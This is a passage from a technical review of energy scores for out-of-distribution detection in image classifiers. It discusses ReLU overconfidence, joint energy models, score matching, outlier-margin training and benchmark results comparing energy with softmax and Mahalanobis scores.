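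The CIFAR-100 result comes from changing the training, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation. But it is less specific to the hypothesis, because almost any account would predict that better features improve detection. The blurring test is harder to explain without the hypothesis, because the class was familiar and the background was intact, and removing the object's detail was enough to eliminate most of the advantage.

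### Far from the data along a ray

None of these mechanisms protects against extremely large inputs. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf prove that scaling up almost any input eventually makes a ReLU network extremely confident.

A ReLU network is piecewise affine. It divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, which traces a ray away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must enter a last one and stay there. From that point on,

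f_k(αx) = α · (v_k · x) + a_k,

where the vector v_k and the number a_k belong to the last region. If one class has the largest slope v_k · x, its lead over the others grows in proportion to α and its softmax probability approaches 1.

The energy score lies within log K of the largest logit, so for large α it is roughly α times the largest slope, and it rises without limit if that slope is positive. Confidence can approach 1 even when every logit is falling, so Hein and colleagues' theorem does not by itself determine whether the energy score rises. But if the mean logit is the same for all inputs, the slopes sum to zero over the classes, and the largest is positive unless they are all zero. SGD with weight decay pushes networks towards a constant mean logit, which makes this unlimited rise more likely. The simplest example is the linear classifier for two bell curves, whose score reached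 18 at x = 10.

Adding the same constant to all of an input's logits can reverse the failure without changing any prediction. In the cat network, subtracting 2 from every weight gives (−1, −2), (−2, −1) and (−3, −1). An extreme input with features (200, 100) used to score 200 and now scores −400. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, analyses networks whose last-layer weights are all negative in this way. Because ReLU features are never negative, every logit falls without limit as the features grow. But larger features now lower the score for familiar images too, so a clear photograph of a cat would score as less familiar than a faint one.

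Pixel values have a limited range, so no real image lies infinitely far along a ray. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how far inputs must be scaled before a network becomes confident. They took 10,000 images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values of each one until the network was 99.9% confident. In a second test, they clipped the scaled images back to the valid range and counted how many the network still classified with more than 95% confidence.

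| Training images | Median multiplier for 99.9% confidence | Above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

They report confidence rather than energy, but a given confidence sets a minimum energy score. With ten classes and a mean logit of zero, a confidence of 99.9% implies a score of at least 8.19, because the other nine classes must share a probability of 0.001. For comparison, the house number in Liu and colleagues' example scored 7.11. The clipped images are valid pictures, mostly saturated noise. A confidence of 95% still implies a score of at least 4.68, about twice the floor.

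A network's outputs can drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs and still grow along a ray. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive α multiplies every logit by α. If an unfamiliar image produces logits a tenth as large as a familiar one does, making its pixel values ten times larger cancels the difference. The drift therefore depends on the condition that input norms are bounded, and Kang and colleagues' theorem also limits the length of the input.

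Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, which behave differently. These networks build each logit from bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, the bumps vanish, so the logits approach zero and the score approaches log K.

### Failures that the familiarity account predicts

If unfamiliar inputs score low because they lack the features the network learned, a new object that has those features should go undetected. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning any feature that separates cats from dogs, and its features for the two animals overlapped heavily. A detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than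 guessing. The energy score is computed from the same features, so it can't reflect a difference that is missing from them.

The problem remains with a thousand classes. Li and colleagues took four ImageNet networks and trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images by their features. This gave it an unfair advantage, since a real detector is not trained on labelled examples of what it must reject. It still could not cleanly separate the harder collections of unfamiliar images from the familiar ones. A nonlinear rule might do somewhat better, but the energy score is a fixed formula that isn't fitted to the unfamiliar images.

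A classifier can confidently mistake a new class for a similar known one, which Lang (2024) calls the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*. *CORE* (2026) points out that when an unfamiliar image produces confident logits, no score computed from those logits, including the energy score, can identify it as unfamiliar. Aguilar et al. (2025), in *Multi-label out-of-distribution detection via evidential learning*, show unfamiliar images that activate several known labels at once, and suggest that shared backgrounds such as sky, grass and sea could be responsible.

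A classifier can also overlook an unfamiliar object when a familiar one is in the same image. Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, give the example of a dog and a shark in the sea, where only the dog belongs to a known class. A standard classifier focused on the dog and had a confidence of 52.90%. Their method, which makes a separate prediction for each part of the image and combines them, lowered the confidence to 20.80%. This single example shows that the failure can happen but not how often, and its figures are for confidence rather than energy.

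On the familiarity account, a shark that triggers no learned features should lower the score no more than the same area of empty water would. A user who needs to know about the shark would have to score each object separately. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) does this for object detectors, which draw a box around each thing they find. It warns that a network trained for a task is free to discard information about objects that play no part in the task. In both detectors it examined, the features that best separated unknown objects from known ones came from one boundary inside the network, and features past that boundary quickly became worse at separating them. Scoring boxes also misses any object that the detector never boxed.

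Detectors can also make the opposite error and flag a known class seen in poor conditions. Huang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet and tested several detectors, including softmax confidence, on corrupted versions of ImageNet photographs. All of the detectors flagged more images as the corruption grew worse. Huang and colleagues count this as success because they define the corrupted images as out-of-distribution. But for a driver-assistance system that has to recognise pedestrians in fog, flagging a pedestrian because of the fog is a false alarm.

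The drift that Kang and colleagues documented is ambiguous in the same way, because all of their shifts preserved the labels. A user cannot tell from a low score whether the class is new or the photograph is bad. Dai and colleagues include a stricter, "full-spectrum" test that counts corrupted and restyled images of known classes as familiar, so it penalizes a detector for rejecting them.

### When the score should follow familiarity

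The evidence supports using the energy score as a measure of familiarity under fairly specific conditions:

- The unfamiliar inputs lack the features that the known classes rely on. Clothes shown to a digit classifier meet this condition, while dogs shown to a classifier that knows cats do not. Training on additional related classes can help, as it did with CIFAR-100.
- Inputs are about as large as the training data and nobody has designed them to mislead the network. Checking that pixel values are valid is not enough, because Hein and colleagues' clipped noise passes that check.
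- The mean logit varies little between inputs and the training classes are roughly balanced. Otherwise the output to which unfamiliar inputs revert may not have a low score.
- Differences in feature length reach the logits. An architecture that fixes the length just before the last layer removes much of what the score uses.
- Each picture shows mainly one object, in conditions that the training data covered. With several objects, the system needs a score for each, and if it must accept sketches or fog, the training data should include them.

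## Experiments that train the energy directly

An ordinary classifier's energy is a by-product of learning the labels. Several groups have instead added a loss term that depends on the per-input constant, or made assumptions about the features that rule the constant out. Such a term can fix the constant without making it depend on the input density. The important question for each method is which quantity is the same in all optimal networks.

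### Adding the likelihood of the input

Grathwohl and colleagues train a network on the joint density of image and label, whose log splits into two parts:

log p_θ(x, y) = log p_θ(y|x) + log p_θ(x).

Raising the first part is ordinary cross-entropy training. The second part equals S(x) − log Z, so it depends on the energy score. Its gradient with respect to the weights θ is

∂ log p_θ(x)/∂θ = [average of ∂E(x′)/∂θ over inputs x′ drawn from p_θ] − ∂E(x)/∂θ.

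A training step lowers the energy of a real image x and raises the average energy of images x′ sampled from the model's current density. The second effect comes from log Z, which depends on the weights.

Suppose only three inputs exist, they make up 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of the training data, and each starts with a score of zero. Each then has a model density of 1/3. The gradient for an input's score, averaged over the data, is the input's frequency minus its model density, which gives +0.37, −0.13 and −0.23. The gradients are all zero only when the model densities equal the frequencies. The scores are then −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, plus the same constant for all three.

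The likelihood gradient has the same form as the cross-entropy gradient, with inputs in place of classes. Cross-entropy stays the same if a different constant is added to all the logits of each input, whereas the likelihood stays the same only if the constant is shared by all inputs, which cannot change how the score ranks them. Adding 1 to the score of the most common input alone would leave every class prediction unchanged but lower the average log-likelihood by 0.09. The joint objective identifies both p(y|x) and p(x) at its optimum, so it would be correct to read the energy score as a density.

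Reaching that optimum is difficult because nobody can draw x′ from p_θ exactly. Grathwohl and colleagues approximate it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts from some image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels:

x_{i+1} = x_i − (α/2) · ∂E(x_i)/∂x_i + ε,

where α is the step size and ε is random noise with variance α. The gradient moves the image towards lower energy, and the noise stops it from settling in one place. With ever smaller steps and no limit on their number, the resulting images would follow p_θ. In practice Grathwohl and colleagues took 20 steps with α fixed at 2. The matching noise would have a standard deviation of 1.41, but they used 0.01, and they acknowledge that this is no longer a valid sampler.

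To save time, they kept a store of 10,000 sampled images and usually continued from one of these, restarting from random pixels 5% of the time. As a side effect, images that had spent little time in the store were almost always frogs, and old ones were almost always cars. With an exact sampler, an image's class would not depend on its age. They also added slight noise to the training photographs, so even perfect training would have fitted the density of noisy photographs.

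The 100 generated images with the highest log p_θ(x) under the trained model were all cars, although CIFAR-10 has equally many images of each class. Within a class, images of centred objects on white backgrounds had the highest values. These rankings could still be correct, because density measures probability per unit of pixel space, and plain images may be concentrated in a small part of that space. Either way, high density is a poor guide to how typical an image is of the dataset.

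### Cost, accuracy and collapse

Each SGLD step takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training, so 20 of them make training roughly 20 times slower, although the abstract says the method "adds little overhead". Without the store of images, sampling had to start afresh each time. The researchers then needed at least 80 steps for stable training, and even those networks eventually diverged.

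The joint network reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.8% for a standard WideResNet. Most of the gap arose because Grathwohl and colleagues removed batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the other images in the batch. That change alone lowered accuracy to 93.6%, and joint training lowered it by a further 0.7 points. On CIFAR-100, joint training lowered accuracy by 2 points, from 74.2% for the same architecture to 72.2%.

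Splitting the objective into a cross-entropy part and a density part helped keep accuracy high. The cross-entropy part needs no sampling, so the sampler's errors affect only the density part. When the model was instead trained to fit the density of images within each class, accuracy fell to 30.1%.

Instability is the more serious problem. The networks regularly diverged, and the researchers had to restart them with a lower learning rate, more sampling steps or a different random seed. They traced the failures to occasional stored images with unusually high energy, which produced gradients far larger than the rest. Limiting the gradients or discarding those images did not solve the problem.

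*Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation* (Knopov, 2026) repeated the experiment six years later and reached a similar accuracy, 92.88%. However, all four training runs collapsed between epochs 115 and 132, even though they used 40 sampling steps from the start and the learning rate had already fallen to its lowest value. In the two logged collapses, the average score of the sampled images dropped from about 0.3 to about −38, while that of the training images changed by about 1. This fits the explanation based on stored images, but Knopov did not keep the records needed to find the image responsible.

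Before the collapse, at epoch 105 of one run, CIFAR-10 images had an average score of 0.26. With ten classes and a mean logit of zero, the score cannot be below 2.30, so the average mean logit must have been below −2. The added objective had clearly moved the constant that cross-entropy leaves free, but it had not produced a stable density. House-number images scored higher on average than CIFAR-10 images at five of that run's seven checkpoints and lower at the other two. Accuracy stayed between 89.8% and 92.9% throughout.

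Knopov also tried a predictor-corrector sampler adapted from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It gave no detectable advantage, though two runs per method could have missed a small one. One of the successors that Knopov reviews replaces SGLD with a bounded search without random noise and generates much more realistic images. Realistic samples don't prove that the density is accurate, because a sampler that runs for a few steps can produce good pictures from a poor energy. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), other variants replace the sampling loop with a separately trained generator, and researchers have tested nearly all of these models only on images.

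### Fitting the slope of the log density

Score matching avoids sampling by fitting the slope of the log density instead of its height. In this literature, the "score" is the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the pixels, which is different from the energy score. The method minimises

J = average over the data of ½ ‖∇log p_θ(x) − ∇log p(x)‖².

Z drops out because it does not vary with x. Adding g(x) to the logits changes the first derivative by ∇g(x), so the objective is sensitive to any shift that varies between neighbouring inputs. Its optimum determines the log density up to a constant, provided the data form one connected region. If photographs of cats and trucks formed two separate regions, each region could have its own constant, and the derivatives would not determine which was more common.

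The true slope is unknown, but integration by parts turns J into an expression that needs only samples of the data:

average over the data of [ trace(∇² log p_θ(x)) + ½ ‖∇log p_θ(x)‖² ] + constant.

The trace is the sum of the second derivatives over all pixels, and it is negative at a peak. The objective therefore favors a density with peaks at the training examples, while the squared slope limits how sharp those peaks can be.

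Srinivas and Fleuret apply score matching to the logit of the correct class, which they read as the log density of images within that class. For the two bell curves centred on +2 and −2, the linear and quadratic classifiers have the same cross-entropy but different score-matching objectives. For the right-hand class, the linear logit 2x − 2 has a slope of 2 and no curvature, so its objective is ½ · 4 = 2. The quadratic logit −(x − 2)²/2 has a curvature of −1 and an average squared slope of 1, so its objective is −1 + ½ = −0.5. The left-hand class gives the same two values. Minimising the objective therefore favours the quadratic classifier, whose energy follows the density.

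Computing the trace exactly for an image takes too much computation, so Srinivas and Fleuret estimated it. They added small random noise v to the image, with standard deviation σ, and averaged (2/σ²) · [f_y(x + v) − f_y(x)], which takes only one extra pass through the network. They also replaced the ReLU activations with a smooth version, because a ReLU network is made of flat pieces and has no curvature to train. Because the fitted density otherwise collapsed into an infinitely sharp spike on each training image, they added a small penalty on the square of the trace.

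### The density hidden in a standard network

Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that ordinary training happens to bring the hidden density close to the true one. To test this, they trained three variants of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 alongside the standard network. The first used score matching. The second used "anti-score-matching", which pushes the trace up to a fixed limit and should make the hidden density worse. The third penalised only the squared slope of the logit.

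They then generated images from each network by starting with random pixels and repeatedly adjusting them to raise the logit of a chosen class. The GAN-test score is the share of these images that an independent classifier assigns to the chosen class.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | GAN-test score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
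| Squared-slope penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |

The networks' gradient maps followed roughly the same order. When the researchers deleted the pixels each map rated least important, the score-matching and squared-slope networks had the best maps and the anti-score-matching network had the worst. The maps from the two better networks explained the standard network more accurately than its own maps did. The experiments changed the training terms directly, so they show that the added terms affect the maps.

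It is less clear that they do so through the density. Raising a class's logit also raises its probability relative to the other classes, so a network could do well on the GAN test just because it has learned features that distinguish a tractor from a bus. The squared-slope penalty is even stronger evidence against the conjecture, because it produced the best GAN-test score even though it is not a density objective.

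If the predicted probabilities match the true label frequencies, that penalty favours a uniform density, much as z-loss does. The logit of the correct class is log p_y + S(x), so its slope is the sum of the slopes of those two terms. Because the probabilities sum to 1 at every input, the slope of log p_y averages to zero over the labels. The average penalty at x is therefore a part that depends only on the class probabilities, plus ½ ‖∇S(x)‖². For given predictions, it is smallest when the energy score is constant. Even so, the network trained with this penalty produced the most recognisable images.

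The most direct measurement also counts against the conjecture. Z cancels when one divides the model density of a noisy image by that of the original, so the ratio is easy to compute:

p_θ(x + η | y) / p_θ(x | y) = exp[f_y(x + η) − f_y(x)],

where η is random noise. A photograph with static added is far less probable than a clean one, so the ratio should be well below 1. In the standard network it was above 1, so the hidden density was higher for noisy images than for real ones. With anti-score-matching it rose even more steeply, while the score-matching and squared-slope networks withstood more noise. For an image that the network classifies confidently, the energy score is almost equal to the correct logit, so a rise in that logit means a higher energy score too.

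These are averages over the dataset, so a minority of images could account for much of the rise. The result also seems to conflict with the finding by Kang and colleagues that noise pulls a network's predictions towards a constant. The amount of noise or the smooth activations might explain the difference, but neither study tested this. Still, a density that rises as an image turns to static is badly wrong about at least one kind of change that matters for detection.

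The experiments do not show that a standard network's hidden density is close to the true density. They support at most a weaker form of the conjecture, that it is better than the hidden density of a network that researchers have deliberately degraded. Srinivas and Fleuret do not settle what would cause any match, but suggest that SGD may implicitly penalise gradient norms. If that penalty acted like the one they added, it would favour a flat energy score, not a log density.

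### Margins against chosen outliers

Liu and colleagues offer a cheaper way to train the energy. They take a finished classifier and train it for ten more epochs on familiar images together with auxiliary outliers, which are unlabelled images from elsewhere. To the cross-entropy they add 0.1 times

average over familiar images of max(0, E(x) − m_in)²
+ average over outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x))².

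The first term penalises familiar images whose energy is above the margin m_in, and the second penalises outliers whose energy is below m_out.

The main text of the paper gives the candidate values as −3, −5 and −7 for m_in and −15 to −27 for m_out. These must be the wrong way round, because with m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, a network could give every image an energy of −10 and incur no penalty. The appendix has them in the right order, with m_in at −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, and m_out at −5 for both. In terms of the energy score, CIFAR-10 images should score at least 23 and outliers at most 5.

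The extra training took about six minutes and reduced FPR95, averaged over six collections of unfamiliar images, from 33.01% to 3.32% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and from 73.60% to 47.55% with CIFAR-100. Test error hardly changed, moving from 5.16% to 4.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.04% to 24.58% on CIFAR-100. Meeting the energy margins need not conflict with classifying accurately because, by the shift proof, a flexible enough network can meet both margins by moving only the per-input constant, without changing any class prediction.

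Meeting the margins does not make the score a density. If no outlier resembles any familiar image, the penalty is zero whenever all familiar images score 23 or more. So a common photograph could score 23 and a rare one 40, or the other way round, without any penalty.

When the two sources overlap, the loss is more specific. Let r be the probability that an input x is familiar, given that it came from an equal mixture of familiar images and outliers. The average penalty at x is r · (E − m_in)² + (1 − r) · (m_out − E)² for energies between the margins, and its minimum is at E = r · m_in + (1 − r) · m_out. With the CIFAR-10 margins, this gives

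S(x) = 5 + 18r.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove the general version. They conclude that the best possible energy ranks inputs exactly as a classifier trained to separate the familiar images from the chosen outliers would. By Bayes' rule,

r = p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)],

where q(x) is the density of the outliers, so the ranking follows the ratio p(x)/q(x).

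Suppose one image has a density of 10 among both the familiar images and the outliers, and another has a density of 1 among the familiar images and 0.01 among the outliers. The first scores 14 and the second 22.8, although the second is ten times rarer in the familiar data. This order is reasonable for a filter, since the second image is much less likely to be an outlier, but it is wrong for anyone who reads the score as log p(x).

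If the score depends on the outliers used in tuning, changing them should change what it detects. Liu and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, and tuning raised their network's AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 0.87 to 0.94. Bitterwolf and colleagues tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier in the same way but used OpenImages, a collection of web photographs. Its FPR95 was 1.44% on held-out OpenImages pictures and 65.60% on CIFAR-100. The softmax confidence of an untuned classifier did slightly better on CIFAR-100, at 60.43%.

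With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the same tuning produced an FPR95 of 92.76% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% for a random score. The two papers also used different training recipes, so the comparison between them isn't controlled. But the density of the familiar images was the same in both, so it cannot explain the change.

The OpenImages-tuned network may have failed because it learned to recognise how the CIFAR pictures were prepared, which would not help it distinguish them from other pictures prepared in the same way. Both CIFAR collections come from 80 Million Tiny Images, and the network also did badly on that collection, with an FPR95 of 53.98%. On the other five test collections, its FPR95 was at most 10.39%.

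### Outliers with a known density

The density ratio does give the input density p(x) when the noise density q(x) is known. An optimal classifier for separating data from equally frequent noise gives odds of p(x)/q(x) that x is data, and multiplying these odds by q(x) recovers p(x). Grathwohl and colleagues mention this method, noise-contrastive estimation, as an alternative to sampling.

If the noise in the example with two bell curves is spread evenly between −10 and 10, q(x) is 0.05 throughout that range. The optimal odds are 3.99 at x = 2 and 0.54 at x = 4. Multiplying them by 0.05 gives the true densities, 0.200 and 0.027. Because the noise density is constant, the odds alone rank the inputs by density. Even the margin loss would therefore ideally rank inputs by density if its outliers were uniform noise, although the scores would still not be log densities.

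Web photographs have no known density, so nobody can convert the ratio that Liu and colleagues' method learns into p(x). Uniform noise has a known density, but almost any network can distinguish a photograph from it. Once a network does so with near certainty, estimating the odds more accurately barely lowers the loss. Grathwohl and colleagues note that noise-contrastive methods are hard to extend to inputs with many dimensions.

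Even a perfect density would rank images in the same order as a classifier trained to distinguish photographs from uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues see no reason why such a classifier should be good at detecting photographs of other classes. On this view, badly fitted models only partly explain why densities have done poorly at detecting unfamiliar images. Training against outliers that resemble real photographs improves detection because it moves the score away from p(x).

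Wu and colleagues object to the energy margins for a different reason. Z changes along with the weights during tuning, so lowering the energy of familiar images does not necessarily raise their density. They plotted an estimate of Z during tuning and found that it fluctuated widely.

To fix this, they use a loss on the difference in energy between a familiar image and an altered one, because Z cancels in that difference. They alter familiar photographs by, for example, rotating, blurring or shuffling them, so the method needs no outside data. They call the loss theoretically rigorous as a form of maximum likelihood.

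Removing Z does not make the objective a likelihood, though. A logistic loss on such differences asks which of two images is the familiar one and which is the altered one. Write q(x) for the density of the altered images. The optimal score difference between inputs a and b is then proportional to

log [p(a)/q(a)] − log [p(b)/q(b)].

The method therefore still learns a ratio, this time against altered photographs. Its results depend on the type of unfamiliar image. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the average FPR95 over six unfamiliar collections fell from 56.26% for the untuned network's energy score to 39.25%. On CIFAR-10, one of the six, it rose from 59.21% to 69.94%.

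### Feature vectors of fixed length

Burapacheep and Li take another route. They add no second loss, but they restrict the features and assume a form for their density. Their network scales every feature vector to length 1, so all the vectors, written z, lie on the surface of a sphere. They then assume that each class follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere:

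p(z | y = c) = A · exp(κ μ_c · z).

Here μ_c is a unit vector pointing to the centre of class c, κ controls how tightly the class clusters around it, and A is a normalising factor that is the same for all classes. The dot product μ_c · z is the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and the class centre. With τ = 1/κ and C equally common classes, their score is

S(z) = τ · log sum_c exp(μ_c · z / τ),

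which is an energy score at temperature τ. Averaging the class densities gives p(z) = (A/C) · sum_c exp(μ_c · z / τ), and therefore

S(z) = τ · log p(z) + a constant.

This is their Theorem 3.1. With τ = 0.1, an image with cosines of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 with three class centres scores 0.900, and an image with cosines of 0.5, 0.3 and 0 scores 0.513. Dividing the difference by τ gives a gap in log density of 3.87, so under the theorem the first feature vector is about 48 times as probable as the second.

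The algebra is correct, but it describes the assumed distribution, just as the interpretation by Grathwohl and colleagues describes the density p_θ(x) that any set of logits defines. The theorem applies to the actual features only if training makes them follow that distribution, which the loss does not require. Burapacheep and Li maximise the probability of each label given the features, p(y|z), which is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy with cosines as logits, although they call their training maximum likelihood estimation.

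The class densities have the same freedom that the logits have in the shift proof. Suppose that the true density of each class is proportional to h(z) · exp(κ μ_c · z) rather than exp(κ μ_c · z), where h(z) is the same for all classes. Then h(z) cancels from p(y|z), so the classifier is still optimal. However, the score lacks the factor h(z) that appears in the true density of the features.

For example, suppose two class centres lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) on the unit circle, and the network only produces features in the upper half of the circle. The points (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have the same cosines with both centres, so they have the same class probabilities and the same score. The first point can occur in the training data, but the second has a density of zero.

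The trained features also seem unlikely to come close to the assumed form. The CIFAR networks were trained with τ = 0.1, so κ = 10. In many dimensions, a von Mises–Fisher distribution with κ = 10 is almost uniform over the sphere. With 512 features, the usual number for the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the average cosine between a feature vector and its class centre would be about 0.02, and with 128 features it would be only about 0.08. Classes this spread out would overlap almost completely, and no classifier could approach the method's 74.28% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

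The real features must therefore cluster far more tightly than the assumed distribution allows. This is expected, because the loss falls as each feature vector moves towards its own class centre and away from the others. A larger κ might describe the features better, but the theorem holds only if training and the score use the same temperature. Burapacheep and Li report that the best temperature for detection roughly matches the training temperature. For their main results, they used validation on artificially corrupted images to choose a temperature of 0.05, half the training value for the CIFAR networks.

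Even if the assumed form were exact, p(z) would be a density over features, not images. The network maps many images to the same feature vector, so they all get the same score. If a network trained to recognize cats but not dogs produces the same features for both, p(z) assigns a dog the same density as a cat, however rare dogs were in training.

The score can still be a good detector. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, its FPR95 averaged 15.27% over three far-OOD collections, compared with 38.39% for the energy score. Burapacheep and Li say their theorem can explain the improvement, but the two scores came from different networks. They computed the energy score with a publicly available classifier trained with cross-entropy. For their own score, they started from a network that had learned to group images of the same class and trained it for another 100 epochs with features of fixed length.

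A fairer comparison is with CIDER, an earlier method that also assumes von Mises–Fisher classes in training but scores an image by its distance to nearby training examples. CIDER's average FPR95 was 24.24%, which suggests that much of the 23-point gain comes from the training rather than the new score. CIDER also pushes the class centres further apart, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the score.

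The new score did not do better on every test. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, its FPR95 was 72.77%, compared with 64.14% for the ordinary energy score.

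## What detection benchmarks show

The energy score became popular because it beat softmax confidence on detection benchmarks. In recent comparisons, which cover many more networks, the advantage is often small or absent. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, computed detection scores for 44 public ImageNet classifiers, from ResNets to large vision transformers, and tested each against five unfamiliar collections. The average FPR95 was 53.0% for the energy score and 52.7% for the maximum softmax probability, so both scores accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images on average. The largest logit alone did slightly better, at 49.0%.

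Several scores that use the features did even better. Müller and Hein's method, Mahalanobis++, scales each feature vector to length 1 and measures its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class average. Its FPR95 averaged 34.9%, and it beat the energy score on all 44 networks.

The near-tie between energy and softmax confidence hides large differences between networks. Energy had the lower FPR95 on 26 of them and softmax confidence on 18. Pretraining seems to matter a great deal. Energy won on 19 of the 20 networks labelled as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, but on only 7 of the other 24. Some architectures appear in both groups:

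| Network | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Softmax FPR95 | Energy FPR95 | Mahalanobis++ FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | No | 61.4 | 90.9 | 44.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 41.7 | 40.1 | 24.3 |
| SwinV2-B | No | 62.4 | 66.2 | 40.1 |
| SwinV2-B | Yes | 43.4 | 35.5 | 26.7 |
| DeiT3-B | No | 59.7 | 82.3 | 46.7 |
| DeiT3-B | Yes | 55.9 | 54.7 | 32.5 |

Every row uses the same familiar photographs, with the same density. Pretraining also improved softmax confidence, which nobody reads as a density, so the energy score's improvement need not mean that pretraining helps a network estimate that density. A broad pretraining collection may also include the classes that a test treats as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues point out that this is true of ImageNet-OOD, whose images all come from ImageNet-21k.

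The training recipe also matters. One ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 95.9% with the energy score, slightly worse than a random score, and 72.0% with softmax confidence. Another ResNet-50, trained with a contrastive loss that groups images of the same class, had 47.3% with energy and 54.0% with softmax confidence. Müller and Hein do not investigate why energy failed on the first network. Label smoothing is one possible cause, because it pushes all training images towards the same score.

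Feature-based scores can also fail. On the contrastive ResNet-50, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 95.5%, and scaling the features to length 1 reduced it to 44.5%. *CORE* warns that this distance depends on a covariance estimate, which can become unreliable when there are many features.

### Why energy and softmax confidence can disagree

The energy score equals the largest logit plus an amount r, and the log of the softmax confidence equals −r, by an identity from the 2020 energy paper. For a fixed largest logit, a larger r therefore raises the energy score and lowers the softmax confidence.

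For the cat image, r is 0.35. If the largest logit stays at 2 and the other classes gain probability, r grows, which raises the energy score and lowers the confidence. Uncertainty between classes therefore makes an input score as slightly more familiar.

The better sign depends on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that the negative sign worked better on a ResNet-50d. On MobileNetV3, a small network for phones, energy had the lowest FPR95 of the three scores, and softmax confidence did much worse. On a Swin transformer, the largest logit did best.

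The disagreement can be large in vision-language models, which classify a photograph by comparing it with the name of each class. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) tested such models on 13 familiar collections without training them further. With ImageNet as the familiar collection, the AUROC was 37.0% for energy, 79.4% for softmax confidence and 84.2% for the largest logit. An unfamiliar image usually had a higher energy score than a familiar one. With the handwritten digits of MNIST as the familiar collection, the AUROC was 99.3% for energy and 85.5% for softmax confidence.

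Energy averaged 69.6% over all 13 collections, compared with 92.0% for the largest logit. This difference must come from r, which can be as large as log 1,000, or 6.91, when 1,000 logits are close together. Vision-language models are not trained with ordinary cross-entropy on a fixed list of classes, so these results are weak evidence about ordinary classifiers, but they do suggest that the formula may work poorly when applied to a new kind of model.

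### Unfamiliar images from inside ImageNet

Most benchmarks take the familiar and unfamiliar images from different sources, so a score can succeed by picking up differences in how the photographs were collected or prepared. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by taking its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier relabelling of the set's 50,000 images had left 2,597 without a class. Annotators re-examined these and kept 655 that showed something they could name but that no ImageNet class covers. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, originally labelled as an electric ray.

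These images were bound to be difficult, because people had already mistaken them for members of a known class. Even the best of the 168 combinations of eight networks and 21 scores had an FPR95 of 64.4%. For EVA02-L, one of the networks, the best score had an FPR95 of 65.0% on these images and 16.9% on NINCO, a hand-checked collection of unfamiliar classes.

The energy score had a lower FPR95 than softmax confidence on seven of the eight networks but also a lower AUROC on five. On EVA02-L, its FPR95 was 67.2%, against 70.5% for softmax, but its AUROC was 68.9%, against 74.4%. Energy rejected slightly more of the unfamiliar images than softmax did at the usual threshold, but it must have accepted more at stricter thresholds. On DINOv3, a recent network pretrained without labels, energy was better by both measures, with an FPR95 of 70.8% against 80.2% and an AUROC of 79.2% against 75.3%. With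 655 images, each FPR95 has a margin of error of up to 3.9 points, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also show that labelling errors distort results on older benchmarks. Some collections that are supposed to contain only unfamiliar classes include pictures of ImageNet classes, and correctly accepting such a picture is scored as an error. For EVA02-L, the best FPR95 on a collection called Species was 40.2% on the full set and 15.1% on a sample from which people had removed these pictures.

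### Leaves, flowers and sentences

Specialised tasks can be harder than the standard benchmarks suggest. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 to sort photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases. It reached a balanced accuracy of 93.4%. Shah then showed it cars, textures and flowers:

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax AUROC | Energy AUROC | Softmax FPR95 | Energy FPR95 |
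|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.482 | 0.516 | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Textures | 0.775 | 0.777 | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| Flowers | 0.415 | 0.404 | 100.0% | 99.6% |

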